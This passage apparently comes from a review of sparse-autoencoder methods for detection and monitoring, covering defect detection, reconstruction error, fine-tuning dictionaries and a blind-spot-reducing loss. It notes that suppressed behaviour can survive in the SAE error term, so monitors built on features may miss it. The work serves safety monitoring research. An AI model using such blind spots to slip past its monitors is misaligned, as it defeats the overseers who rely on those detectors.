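Some systems edit features before passing the activation to a detector. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) applies this method to detecting defects in images. The detector compares each image patch with the most similar patch from normal images, and an SAE splits the difference between them into features. The researchers used a multimodal language model to classify features as signs of either defects or harmless changes such as lighting, then strengthened the defect features and deleted the harmless ones.

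Replacing each difference with its reconstruction lowered the average AUROC from 0.872 to 0.837. Adding the error back after editing the features avoided this loss, and the edited system reached 0.886. The dictionary had only 64 features, four of them active at a time, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about SAEs for language models. Still, adding the error back takes almost no extra work and should apply to any detector that uses an edited activation.

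The same precaution is a weakness when the aim is to suppress a behaviour. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that the error can still carry a behaviour that someone has suppressed through chosen features.

### Training dictionaries for detection

A team could also try to move the missing evidence into the features by fine-tuning the SAEs. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on chats, which closed about half the gap between probes on a few features and probes on the full activation. But on unfamiliar prompts, the gap between probes on the reconstruction and probes on the full activation shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have been better at gathering scattered evidence into fewer features than at recovering evidence from the error. Including the probes' training prompts in the fine-tuning data made no significant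 difference.

*FailSAE* (2026) trains SAEs on vision-language models to also predict when the model will fail. This improved failure prediction but raised the reconstruction error from 0.0015 to 0.0019, an increase of about a quarter. *FailSAE* describes the effect as minimal, and a team might reasonably accept it for a better monitor. The method needs examples of failures, so it is most useful for behaviour that an ordinary probe could also learn to detect.

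*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ in one important respect, such as "3 doses" and "8 doses", and measures how far the list of feature strengths moves between them, relative to its length. The training loss penalizes cases where some changes move the list much less than others. Across GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, the weakest fifth of these movements rose by 0.06 to 0.13 on this scale, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

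The gain extended to kinds of change that Balogh had not used in training, which is encouraging for a monitor that must handle unexpected behaviour. But harmless changes of wording could also move the features further, so a larger response is not necessarily more reliable. Balogh treats the benefit for practical tasks as a separate question. A safety team would need to check whether a detector using the new features catches more bad cases at the same false-alarm rate.
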